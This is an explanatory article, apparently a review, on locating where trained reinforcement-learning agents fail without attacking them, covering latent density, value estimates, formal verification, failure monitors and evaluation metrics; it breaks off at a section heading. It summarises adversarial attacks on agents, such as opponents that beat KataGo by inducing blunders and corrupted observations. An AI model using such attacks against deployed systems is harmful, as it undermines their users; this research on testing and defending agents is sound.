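# Finding where a trained agent is likely to fail without attacking it

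## What is a brittle decision region, and what counts as looking for it without an attack?

A brittle region is a set of situations in which a trained decision-making system fails often, or in which a small change in the situation or the chosen action causes a large loss. Systems with excellent average performance can have such regions. A well-known example is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into serious blunders. These opponents don't play Go well, and amateurs easily defeat them (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025).

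Wang and colleagues found the weakness by attacking the agent. The alternative is to examine quantities that the agent's networks already produce: how common an internal state is, how much reward the agent predicts, how far several networks disagree, and how internal states group together.

### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state $s$, and takes an action $a$. The environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world, then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r$. One complete run is an episode. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that lands a spaceship. Its state includes its position, its angle and whether its landing legs touch the ground. It can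 fire the main engine, fire a side thruster or do nothing, and it earns reward for landing in the right place.

The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Two functions describe the return that a policy can expect:

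$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

$V$ is the value of being in a state, and $Q$ is the value of taking a particular action there and following the policy afterwards. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the same quantities for the best possible policy. Many agents have a network that estimates $V$ or $Q$ from experience, but these estimates may be wrong in states the agent rarely visited during training.

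A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple numerical units. The values of those units for a given input are called activations. A layer of 100 units therefore turns every state into a list of 100 numbers, which is a point in a 100-dimensional space called the latent space. States that the network processes similarly lie close together in this space, even if they look different to a person.

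Uncertainty about what will happen next comes from two sources. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the outcome of an episode as $c(x, Z)$, which equals 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Here $x$ is the starting condition, which a tester can choose, and $Z$ collects all the randomness that the tester can neither observe nor control. The failure rate from $x$ is then

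$$f(x) = P\big(c(x,Z) = 1\big).$$

Suppose wind gusts topple a walking robot in three out of ten runs from a certain starting pose. A tester who knows this failure rate still cannot tell whether the next run will fail, and that uncertainty is irreducible. A tester who has watched only two runs is also uncertain about the rate itself. This second uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and more runs would reduce it. A state can be familiar to an agent and still be risky, or unfamiliar and safe.

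### Flips, errors and high stakes

The word "brittle" covers three conditions that people often confuse. A small change can flip the agent's action, the action can be wrong, or the agent can be in a state where a single wrong action has serious consequences.

Take the flip. Let $d(s,s')$ be a measure of distance between states. The action in $s$ is unstable at scale $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min\{\, d(s,s') : \pi(s') \neq \pi(s) \,\} \le \varepsilon.$$

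The left-hand side is the distance to the nearest state across a decision boundary, the border between states where the policy prefers one action and states where it prefers another. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) shows that, for suitably regular problems, these boundaries are enough to reconstruct an optimal policy. The distance depends heavily on the choice of $d$. For agents that read continuous sensors, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) follows the usual convention of measuring the largest change in any one coordinate, so the permitted changes fill a box around $s$. If the actions are also continuous, almost any change of state alters the action slightly, so one has to measure how much the action changes rather than check whether it changes.

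*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes the flip distance exactly in small discrete worlds. Its algorithm starts from one state and searches outward in unit steps, such as a move of one cell or a different destination. It records the nearest states where the agent chooses a different action and the connected region where the action stays the same. In a grid navigation task, the region around one state contained 16 states. The region around another contained 2, and there almost any change of position or direction made the agent choose something other than moving forward.

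A small region is not always a defect, though. In a taxi simulation, Elashkin and Grumberg placed the taxi at its passenger's location. The fully trained agent correctly chose to pick the passenger up, and it kept to this choice over only 3 states because a pickup makes sense almost nowhere else. The untrained agent drove into a wall, but it did so consistently over 9 states, so it looks more robust by the flip measure alone.

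The agent that drives into a wall has a different problem: its action is wrong. With a tolerance $\delta$ for small losses, the condition is

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s)) > \delta.$$

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the traditional definition of a near-optimal policy, which requires $V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$ to stay within a tolerance in every state. This difference includes the effects of all the mistakes the agent makes later. The formula above measures only the effect of the decision made in state $s$, so it is more useful for locating a fault.

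Unfortunately, nobody knows $V^*$ or $Q^*$ for most realistic tasks. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, get around this by training a second agent, the challenger, on recordings of the first. They start both from the same state and report an issue whenever the challenger earns more:

$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}}) > R(\tau_{\text{agent}}) + \delta.$$

Across five simulated control tasks, this procedure found an average of 2,518 issues per task. With $\delta$ set to zero, the count includes cases in which the agent lost very little. These suboptimal choices are distinguished from safety failures such as crashes. A challenger's failure to win is also treated as evidence that the agent is already close to optimal. That seems too generous, since a challenger trained on the agent's own runs may well share its blind spots.

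In a high-stakes state the agent may be doing exactly the right thing, but a single departure from it would be very expensive. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare a car on an empty motorway, where slight changes of speed or steering hardly matter, with a car behind a vehicle that has just slammed on its brakes. They call a state critical if the best action is worth much more than an action picked at random:

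$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s) > t,$$

where $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the plain average of the $Q$ values of all actions available in $s$, and $t$ is a threshold. For policies that choose actions with some randomness they also offer a version without $Q$: a state is critical if the policy concentrates its probability on few actions, that is, if the entropy of $\pi(\cdot|s)$ is low. In their experiments the version with $Q$ was more reliable.

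Other formulas for the stakes give different answers. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of $Q$ across actions, and *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts that kind of variability on a scale from 0 to 1. A training method called WocaR-RL, which Andam and colleagues review, subtracts the value of the worst action instead of the average one: $V^\pi(s) - \min_a \underline{Q}(s,a)$, where $\underline{Q}$ predicts the return under interference by an attacker. (The published code, Andam and colleagues found, leaves this weighting out.)

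It matters whether we compare the best action with the average or the worst. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight road with no traffic. The state looks harmless, but a sudden turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall. Suppose nine of ten possible actions are worth 10 and the tenth is worth −90. The average is 0, so the best action beats a random one by only 10 on average, but it beats the worst by 100. Which figure matters depends on how likely the tenth action is, and the paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions.

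Any of the three conditions can hold without the others. Where many nearby states lead to similar futures, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one can remove nearly all the information from an observation without destroying the agent's ability to recover. A flip there does almost no harm. When a collision is already unavoidable, all actions have about the same low value. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out that the formula of Huang and colleagues does not mark such a state as critical, although the agent is about to crash. The action is not wrong either, because the error happened earlier and no better action exists now.

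For this reason the failure rate $f$ has to stay separate from all three formulas. A region is brittle if the failure rate in it is high, or if the stakes are high and a small disturbance is enough to cause the bad action.

### Where looking ends and attacking begins

An attack-free signal is a number that an engineer can compute without searching for an input or opponent that makes the agent fail. The engineer can compute it from the trained network's weights and activations, records of ordinary runs, and other networks trained for the same job.

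Gross and colleagues use their spaceship example to illustrate the main ways of searching for failure. Search-based testing looks for starting conditions, such as a high altitude with little fuel, from which the landing goes wrong. Metamorphic testing changes the world in a way whose effect the tester can predict (stronger gravity should lead to more thrust) and flags the runs that break the prediction. Adversarial testing corrupts the agent's observations, for example with a false altitude reading that makes it fire its thrusters too late. Fuzz testing, which He and colleagues use, automatically mutates starting situations and keeps the promising ones for further mutation. Training an opponent to beat one particular agent, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, also counts as searching for failure.

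Some methods don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Elashkin and Grumberg alter states and check which action the policy outputs, but they never run an episode to see whether anything bad follows. Their method searches for changed decisions rather than failures, and it is closer to perturbation testing than to passive measurement. Interval bound propagation and related techniques raise the opposite difficulty. They take a box of permitted changes around a state and calculate, from the weights alone, provable limits on the network's output anywhere in the box. This involves no search, but someone must choose the box's size and shape, which amounts to guessing about the attacker.

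The method that Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) present in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* is the hardest to classify. They train an image generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play, then search the generator's latent space for frames with a chosen property, such as a low $Q$ value for even the best action, or a high value for one action and a low value for another. The search resembles an attack because it produces new inputs, but it is guided by the agent's value estimate and not by any observed failure.

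In the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames that maximised the value of each action in turn. Many frames for every action showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although surfacing is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low. In ordinary runs, the agent did mostly die of suffocation. They also trained an agent in a driving simulator with careful pedestrians and generated the states it valued least. These contained cars and traffic lights but never a person about to be hit, and the agent did run people over once pedestrians stopped paying attention. The driving result is weaker evidence because they had designed both driving environments to produce this kind of flaw. By the strict definition, the method is a search, but reading the same value estimate on states from ordinary runs is attack-free.

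Agents fail far more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues train a network on failures logged during that period to predict $f(x)$ for the finished agent. They then draw starting conditions at random and run the agent from the ones with the highest predicted risk. For a simulated humanoid, this reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from about 110,000 to 33. The predictor needs no new attack, but unlike the signals in the strict sense, it needs examples of failure. It also relies on the weaker agents from early training failing in ways related to how the final agent fails.

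### What a team gains by not attacking

The obvious reason to look without an attack is that attacks take a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Testing six training methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment, even though the simulated robots' networks had only two layers of 64 units. Reading a value estimate or an activation takes a single pass through an existing network. Measuring disagreement among several networks takes more computation because it requires training the additional ones, but that amount is fixed and does not grow with the number of conceivable attacks.

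Coverage is a less obvious reason to look for failures without an attack. Random testing also needs no attacker, but Uesato and colleagues note that it takes at least $1/p$ episodes to become confident that a failure rate is below $p$. Their humanoid agent had trained for 300,000 episodes, and a tester would have needed more than another 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. Attacks find failures sooner, but they tend to find the same kind repeatedly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a series of new opponents against improved versions of KataGo, and most of the reliable attacks were variants of the one already known, in which the program misjudges a ring-shaped group of stones. An attack-free signal assigns a number to every state in a log, even if nothing went wrong in that log. It can't score states that no log contains unless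 someone supplies them.

A team that tests by attack also has to guess the attacker's method. Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of one attack against six defended agents and selected the strongest 5% for each agent. The six selections overlapped little, so an agent can appear robust because the tester tuned the attacks on a different one. In Go, after KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training, the program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that opponent with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and it won 92% of games. They also tested a defence built through nine alternating rounds of attack and repair, and another that used a different network architecture. New opponents defeated both.

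Training against one kind of disturbance may make an agent more vulnerable to another. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Korkmaz found that robust training gave Atari agents a separate set of sensitive directions, which fluctuated far more over time than those of ordinary agents. Her earlier *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that robustly trained agents were more fragile than ordinary ones under disturbances that did not depend on the policy. A signal that isn't tied to a particular attack avoids this problem, provided that it tracks failure.

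### Five states for comparison

The table below gives invented numbers for five states of an imaginary agent that can go left or right. The latent coordinate $z$ is a single number that stands in for the agent's internal representation of the state, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. Three networks trained for the same job each estimate $Q$ for both actions, and the table always lists their estimates in the same order. The agent goes right in all five states. The true failure rate is the share of runs through the state that end in failure, which a real team would not know.

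| State | Description | $z$ | $Q$ for "left" (three networks) | $Q$ for "right" (three networks) | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common and easy | 0.2 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9 | 1% |
| B | Common and beside a drop | 0.5 | −10, −11, −9 | 8, 8, 8 | 3% |
| C | Rare and harmless | 3.0 | 6, 3, 9 | 7, 10, 4 | 1% |
| D | Rare and dangerous | 3.2 | 4, 1, 7 | 5, 9, 1 | 60% |
| E | A familiar-looking blind spot | 0.4 | 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9 | 90% |

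## How can a signal be tested against failures found later?

To learn whether a signal tracks the true failure rate, a team has to find failures without using the signal, then check what the signal's value was in those places.

Before anyone looks for failures, the team should fix which network and layer the signal comes from, how to calculate it, whether high or low values indicate danger, and where the alarm threshold lies. If the signal also guides the search, most failures will turn up where the signal is high because nobody looked elsewhere. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *EgoOddball*, which tested failure monitors for robots. They froze the monitors' weights and thresholds and stated how large an improvement they would regard as useful before running new episodes. In their first test, one task left only four successful runs for a key comparison, one fewer than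 their minimum, so they declared the test failed rather than adding episodes.

### Where the failures come from

Random testing samples situations as often as the agent will meet them, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But some agents, like the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested, fail so rarely that random testing may find no failures to compare the signal with.

Fuzz testing and trained adversaries mostly find failures that their search can easily reach. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that gradient-based attacks explore only a small neighbourhood of each starting point. Such a search may find nothing even when there are unsafe states elsewhere. Comparing a signal with the search results would then count those states as safe and penalise the signal for correctly flagging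 them.

Formal verification calculates from the network's weights which inputs in a chosen region produce a forbidden action. It covers states that no test has visited, but it gives every input in the region equal weight, however unlikely. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) introduced the percentage of the input region that is unsafe as a measure, and warns that this percentage is not the probability of a violation in ordinary use. Someone also has to define the forbidden action, and most tools check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that an agent can pass such a check at every step and still end up in an unsafe state because small errors accumulate.

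Records of real operation contain the failures that matter most, but usually only a few of them, and only from conditions that have already occurred. Human intervention also affects these records. In the robot trials in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator stopped failing attempts, so the point at which a recorded attempt ends partly reflects the operator's judgement.

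These biases differ, so a signal that predicts failures from two or three sources is far more convincing than one that scores high on a single source.

### Pairs, ranks and alarms

The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, one can calculate it by counting pairs. Take every combination of a failing case $i$ from the set $F$ and a safe case $j$ from the set $S$. The signal $s$ earns one point if it is higher in the failing case and half a point for a tie:

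$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|S|}\sum_{i \in F}\sum_{j \in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big).$$

In the five-state table, count D and E as failing and A, B and C as safe. Pairing each failing state with each safe one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Suppose a signal equals 9 in D and 2 in E, and 1, 2 and 5 in A, B and C. Its value in D is higher than in all three safe states, which gives 3 points. Its value in E is higher than in A, the same as in B and lower than in C, which adds 1.5 points, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Each of the next four sections scores its signal on the same six pairs. Six invented pairs cannot establish which signal is best, but they make it easy to see which failure a signal misses.

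AUROC treats D, where 60% of runs fail, exactly like E, where 90% do. Rank correlation uses more of this information. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through all pairs of states and checks whether the signal and the failure rate put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement, and a variant called $\tau_b$ corrects for ties.

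A team also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. The detection rate is the share of failing runs with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists balanced accuracy among the usual measures.

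Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure, and researchers disagree about which alarms should count. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failing run as detected if a warning appears at any step. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) adds a stricter score that counts only alarms raised by the time of failure. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) is stricter still and requires the alarm to stay on without interruption until the equipment breaks down.

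Even an alarm that precedes the failure may be too late to help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each saved state. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failing runs contained a point from which the robot had an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. In those 14 runs, the last such point came at a median of step 44. One monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average, which was 87 steps before the runs timed out but well after that median.

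### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a team runs 10,000 episodes and 1% of them fail. A signal flags 80% of the failing episodes and 20% of the successful ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 0.2 × 9,900 = 1,980 false ones, so only 80 of 2,060 alarms, or 3.9%, are right. This share is low because successful episodes outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, not because the signal is especially poor. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.8%.

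Even if only 3.9% of alarms are right, they may be good enough for directing tests. A tester would need to examine about 100 randomly chosen episodes to see one failure, but only about 26 from the flagged group. Examining the 2,060 flagged episodes instead of all 10,000 would reveal 80 of the 100 failures. If failures were a hundred times rarer, far fewer alarms would be right, but the flagged group would still contain about four times as many failures per episode as a random sample. That improvement is useful as long as a test that finds no failure takes little effort. The other 20 failures are among the 7,940 unflagged episodes, so some tests should cover those too.

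Tests chosen this way overstate how often the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that situation $x$ normally occurs and $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester selects it. The estimate is unbiased as long as every situation in which the agent can fail has some chance of being selected. It varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the agent's failure rate from $x$. Using a rough prediction of $f$ makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

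If an alarm stops a working robot, false alarms are much more expensive. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting costs as much as never intervening:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T - t)}{K}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the detection rate, $c$ the penalty for one step, $T - t$ the number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and $K$ the penalty for a needless restart. In the setting with the alarms at step 133, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor detected 88% of them. With penalties measured in restarts, this gives $f^* \approx 0.159 \times 0.079 / 1.24$, or about 1%. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In the two main settings, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step. These figures depend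 on the assumed penalties. They also count only the time saved by stopping early, which was the only benefit in these simulations, so many more false alarms would be justified for a robot that could injure someone.

### Mapping unsafe inputs by formal verification

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) verified agents that had looked safe in ordinary tests. Their measure, the Adversarial Rate, is the percentage of the input domain in which the network chooses a forbidden action. Their program ProVe applies interval bound propagation to a box of inputs, calculating layer by layer the lowest and highest values each unit could reach. In one of their examples, inputs between 0 and 1 lead to an output somewhere between −5 and 9. This proves that the output never exceeds 10, but it doesn't settle whether the output always stays below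 5, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one. ProVe therefore splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, where the ranges are tighter. It continues until every part is clearly safe, clearly unsafe or smaller than a set limit, and then adds up the unsafe parts.

The first test environment, Jumping World, is a grid on which the agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Four sensors detect whether the neighbouring cells are blocked, and the agent must never move towards a blocked cell. This rule covers every possible collision, so an Adversarial Rate of zero would prove that the agent cannot collide. The agent also receives its position, with a random error of up to half a cell in each direction, but doesn't need it to obey the rule.

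Corsi and colleagues tested 25 agents from five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each agent performed about 120,000 actions without a collision, but their Adversarial Rates were between 0.05% and 0.09%. If the visited states had been spread evenly over the input domain, each agent would have hit roughly 60 to 108 violations. The agents evidently avoid unsafe inputs in ordinary play, so the Adversarial Rate is a poor estimate of everyday risk. When the agents started close to the violations that ProVe had found, they collided in 1.1% to 2.1% of cases.

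The contrast was greater for a wheeled robot that navigates by 15 distance readings, although the rules covered only some of the possible collisions. Five agents with Adversarial Rates of 0.8% to 2.8% collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that began near verified unsafe inputs. Four agents trained with a different algorithm collided in 12% to 34% of runs that began near such inputs. In the published figures, ranking the four agents by unsafe share gives the same order as ranking them by collisions near unsafe inputs ($\tau = 1$), but for the five agents the two rankings agree on only six of ten pairs ($\tau = 0.2$). These samples are too small to establish whether a larger unsafe share goes with more collisions nearby.

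An agent's unsafe inputs cluster in particular parts of the domain, and those parts differ between agents, even agents with the same design, training method and level of success. Corsi and colleagues checked this on the robot task by starting four agents near the unsafe inputs of a fifth. The four collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual, compared with 17% to 21% when started near their own unsafe inputs. A fair test therefore has to use failures of the same network that produced the signal, because another network's failures could make a good signal look useless.

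Unsafe regions also move during training. Corsi and colleagues mapped these regions for one Jumping World agent at several points over its last 60 updates. The unsafe share fell by more than half in a cell near the bottom left of the grid, which had the highest share at the start of this period, and rose 34-fold in a cell near the top right. So a team that continues training after measuring a signal has to measure it again.

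This seems to conflict with how well Uesato and colleagues predicted a finished agent's falls from those of its earlier versions, but the failures are of different kinds. A fall develops over a whole episode from an awkward starting pose, which is probably difficult for every version of the agent, whereas ProVe finds single wrong decisions in small regions of the input domain.

Larger networks had larger unsafe shares on average, rising from 0.09% in the smallest design to 0.20% in the largest in Jumping World, and from 1.69% to 4.59% in navigation. The type of unit made no consistent difference.

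Exact calculation soon becomes too slow as networks grow, so other methods accept a small, controlled error. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) present one such program, ε-ProVe, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It tests $n$ random points in each box. If all are safe, at least a fraction $R$ of the box is safe with confidence $1 - R^n$. For $R$ = 99.5% and a confidence of 99.9%, a single box needs about 1,380 points. They used 3,500 so that the guarantee held for thousands of boxes at once. On one small network, ε-ProVe put the safe share at 43.69% in 0.3 seconds, while an exact count took 196 minutes and gave 44.46%.

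Its successor, RF-ProVe (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*), uses many shallow decision trees to propose the boxes. On a difficult aerospace control task, it covered 90% of the region of interest in 66 seconds with 136 boxes, and about 0.3% of their volume was wrong. A method with strict guarantees covered 79% after 656 seconds.

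Engineers already use maps of safe and unsafe regions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a safety override that engages only outside regions a verifier has proved safe. Clement and colleagues draw training examples from mapped unsafe regions, which shortened certification on every benchmark they tried. According to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, verifiers still largely cannot handle transformer networks, agents with memory, long sequences of decisions or rare events.

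For small agents, such a map would be good ground truth. A team could draw states from its safe and unsafe boxes and calculate any signal's AUROC directly. Corsi and colleagues did not test density, value estimates, disagreement or clusters this way.

### Other explanations for a good score

A signal can score well without detecting danger, for example by tracking elapsed time. In many robot tests, a successful run ends when the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time runs out. Li and colleagues compared FIPER, a monitor that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next actions, with a clock that uses no sensor data and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. On a task called PushT, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. They then ran 816 new episodes with another robot-control model and found that changing only the stopping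 rule raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

The remedy is to compare only runs that are still in progress at the same step. The clock then scores 0.5, because all the runs have been going for the same time. A quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.547 on a sorting task and 0.601 on a stacking task, but on PushT it was no better than chance at any point examined. The choice of comparison can also almost reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock on the sorting task, and 14 of the 15 pairs changed order between the full runs and the quarter mark, so $\tau = (1 - 14)/15 \approx -0.87$.

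Movement causes similar trouble because a stuck robot arm hardly moves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a monitor that only counts the time since the arm last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over full runs and 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run. A signal from inside the network should therefore beat a simple baseline that uses the robot's positions and actions. In the second frozen test by Li and colleagues, with 1,248 episodes, adding camera images to such a baseline raised AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 they had set as the smallest useful gain.

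Mixing easy and hard tasks can also inflate a score. On a set of ten robot tasks, Li and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.843 from each task's failure rate alone, without using any data from the individual runs.

Tuning a signal on the failures it is supposed to predict also inflates its score. The published settings for FIPER came from its test runs. When Li and colleagues chose the settings on one half of the runs and scored the other half, a version of accuracy that rewards early alarms fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on one task. Thresholds may transfer even less well to new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate on new data was 26.5%.

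Neighbouring states in an episode look alike and share the same outcome, so 200 steps of one episode are not 200 independent tests. Counting each episode once helps, but episodes of related tasks also tend to fail together. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first estimated how many extra restarts one monitor caused by resampling episodes, which gave a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.14 per completed task. When they resampled the ten underlying tasks instead, the interval widened to 0.02 to 0.28.

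## Does low density in the agent's internal representation mark where it fails?

An agent learns from the states it visits, so one would expect it to do worse in states unlike any of them. Latent density measures how common the agent's activations in a given state are among those it produces in normal operation, and low density is a warning that the agent may fail in that state.

### From activations to a score

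The engineer runs the agent under normal conditions and records the activations of one or more layers at every time step as a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. The engineer then fits a probability model $p(h)$ to most of these vectors, checks it on the rest, and scores each new state by $-\log p(h)$, which is higher for less familiar states.

A Gaussian mixture describes the recordings as $K$ overlapping clouds of points:

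$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma_k|}}\, \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (h-\mu_k)\Big).$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is the share of points that belong to it. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes how wide the cloud is in each direction and which activations rise and fall together. For a walking robot, different clouds might correspond to different phases of a stride.

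The exponent contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, $M(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, which measures distance in units of normal variation. A deviation of 2 is unremarkable in a direction where the activations usually vary by 10, and extreme where they vary by 0.1. With only one cloud, $-\log p(h)$ equals $M(h)/2$ plus a constant, so the two scores rank all states identically. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fit one cloud for each action $c$ that the agent can choose and take the distance to the nearest:

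$$M(s) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

If each cloud were Gaussian, at most 5% of normal states would have a distance above 67.5 in 50 dimensions. An engineer can therefore set an alarm threshold without having seen any anomalies.

A normalizing flow replaces the clouds with a neural network $f$. The network is invertible, and training teaches it to turn the recorded vectors into samples from a standard normal distribution. The density is then

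$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(h);\,0, I\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for stretching. If, in one dimension, $f$ doubles all lengths around $h$, the original points are twice as tightly packed as the points $f$ maps them to, so the density at $h$ is twice the density at $f(h)$. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted a flow to the internal features of an image classifier. After one pass through the data, the flow distinguished the classifier's usual photographs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.982.

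The choice of layer determines which differences between states can affect the score, because two states with the same activations in that layer get the same score under any density model. Layers near the input preserve more of the scene, including details irrelevant to the task, while layers near the output keep mainly what the policy uses to choose an action.

Zhang and colleagues found that the plain distance can miss frames a person would easily recognise as abnormal, yet detect changes that are hard for a person to see. They recorded the last hidden layer of agents playing six Atari games, reduced its 512 activations to the 50 directions of greatest variation, and tested on equal numbers of normal and abnormal frames, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the abnormal frames came from a completely different game, the distance scored between 49.4% and 51.1% in 8 of 12 pairings. It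 scored 88% to 99.8% when they were ordinary frames with small changes computed to push the policy towards its least likely action. Those changes are designed to alter the network's output, so they have to alter its last hidden layer.

A robust version of the distance fits each cloud to the most compact subset of the recordings and ignores stray points. Its accuracy was 89% or more in 9 of the 12 pairings with foreign games. But it depends on clean recordings, so someone has to decide what counts as a normal run. For an agent that plays Breakout, accuracy on frames from Space Invaders fell from about 92% to 57% when 1% of the recorded frames were abnormal.

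Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy mostly improved as they kept more directions. Directions in which normal activations hardly vary are useful because any movement along them stands out. But each added direction requires more recordings, because a full covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries to estimate, which is 1,275 for 50 dimensions, 8,256 for 128 and more than 131,000 for 512.

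### Scoring the five states

The $z$ values in the five-state table are already standardised, so a standard normal distribution can serve as the density model. The score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + z^2/2$, or about $0.92 + z^2/2$.

| State | $z$ | Negative log density | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and easy | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1% |
| B, common and beside a drop | 0.5 | 1.04 | 3% |
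| C, rare and harmless | 3.0 | 5.42 | 1% |
| D, rare and dangerous | 3.2 | 6.04 | 60% |
| E, familiar-looking blind spot | 0.4 | 1.00 | 90% |

D scores higher than all three safe states, which gives 3 points. E scores higher than A but lower than B and C, which gives 1. The AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. C is a false alarm, and the signal misses E, the most dangerous state, because any threshold low enough to catch E would also flag B and C. A more accurate density model wouldn't help, because E is common and its true density is high.

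### An opponent that wins by lying on the ground

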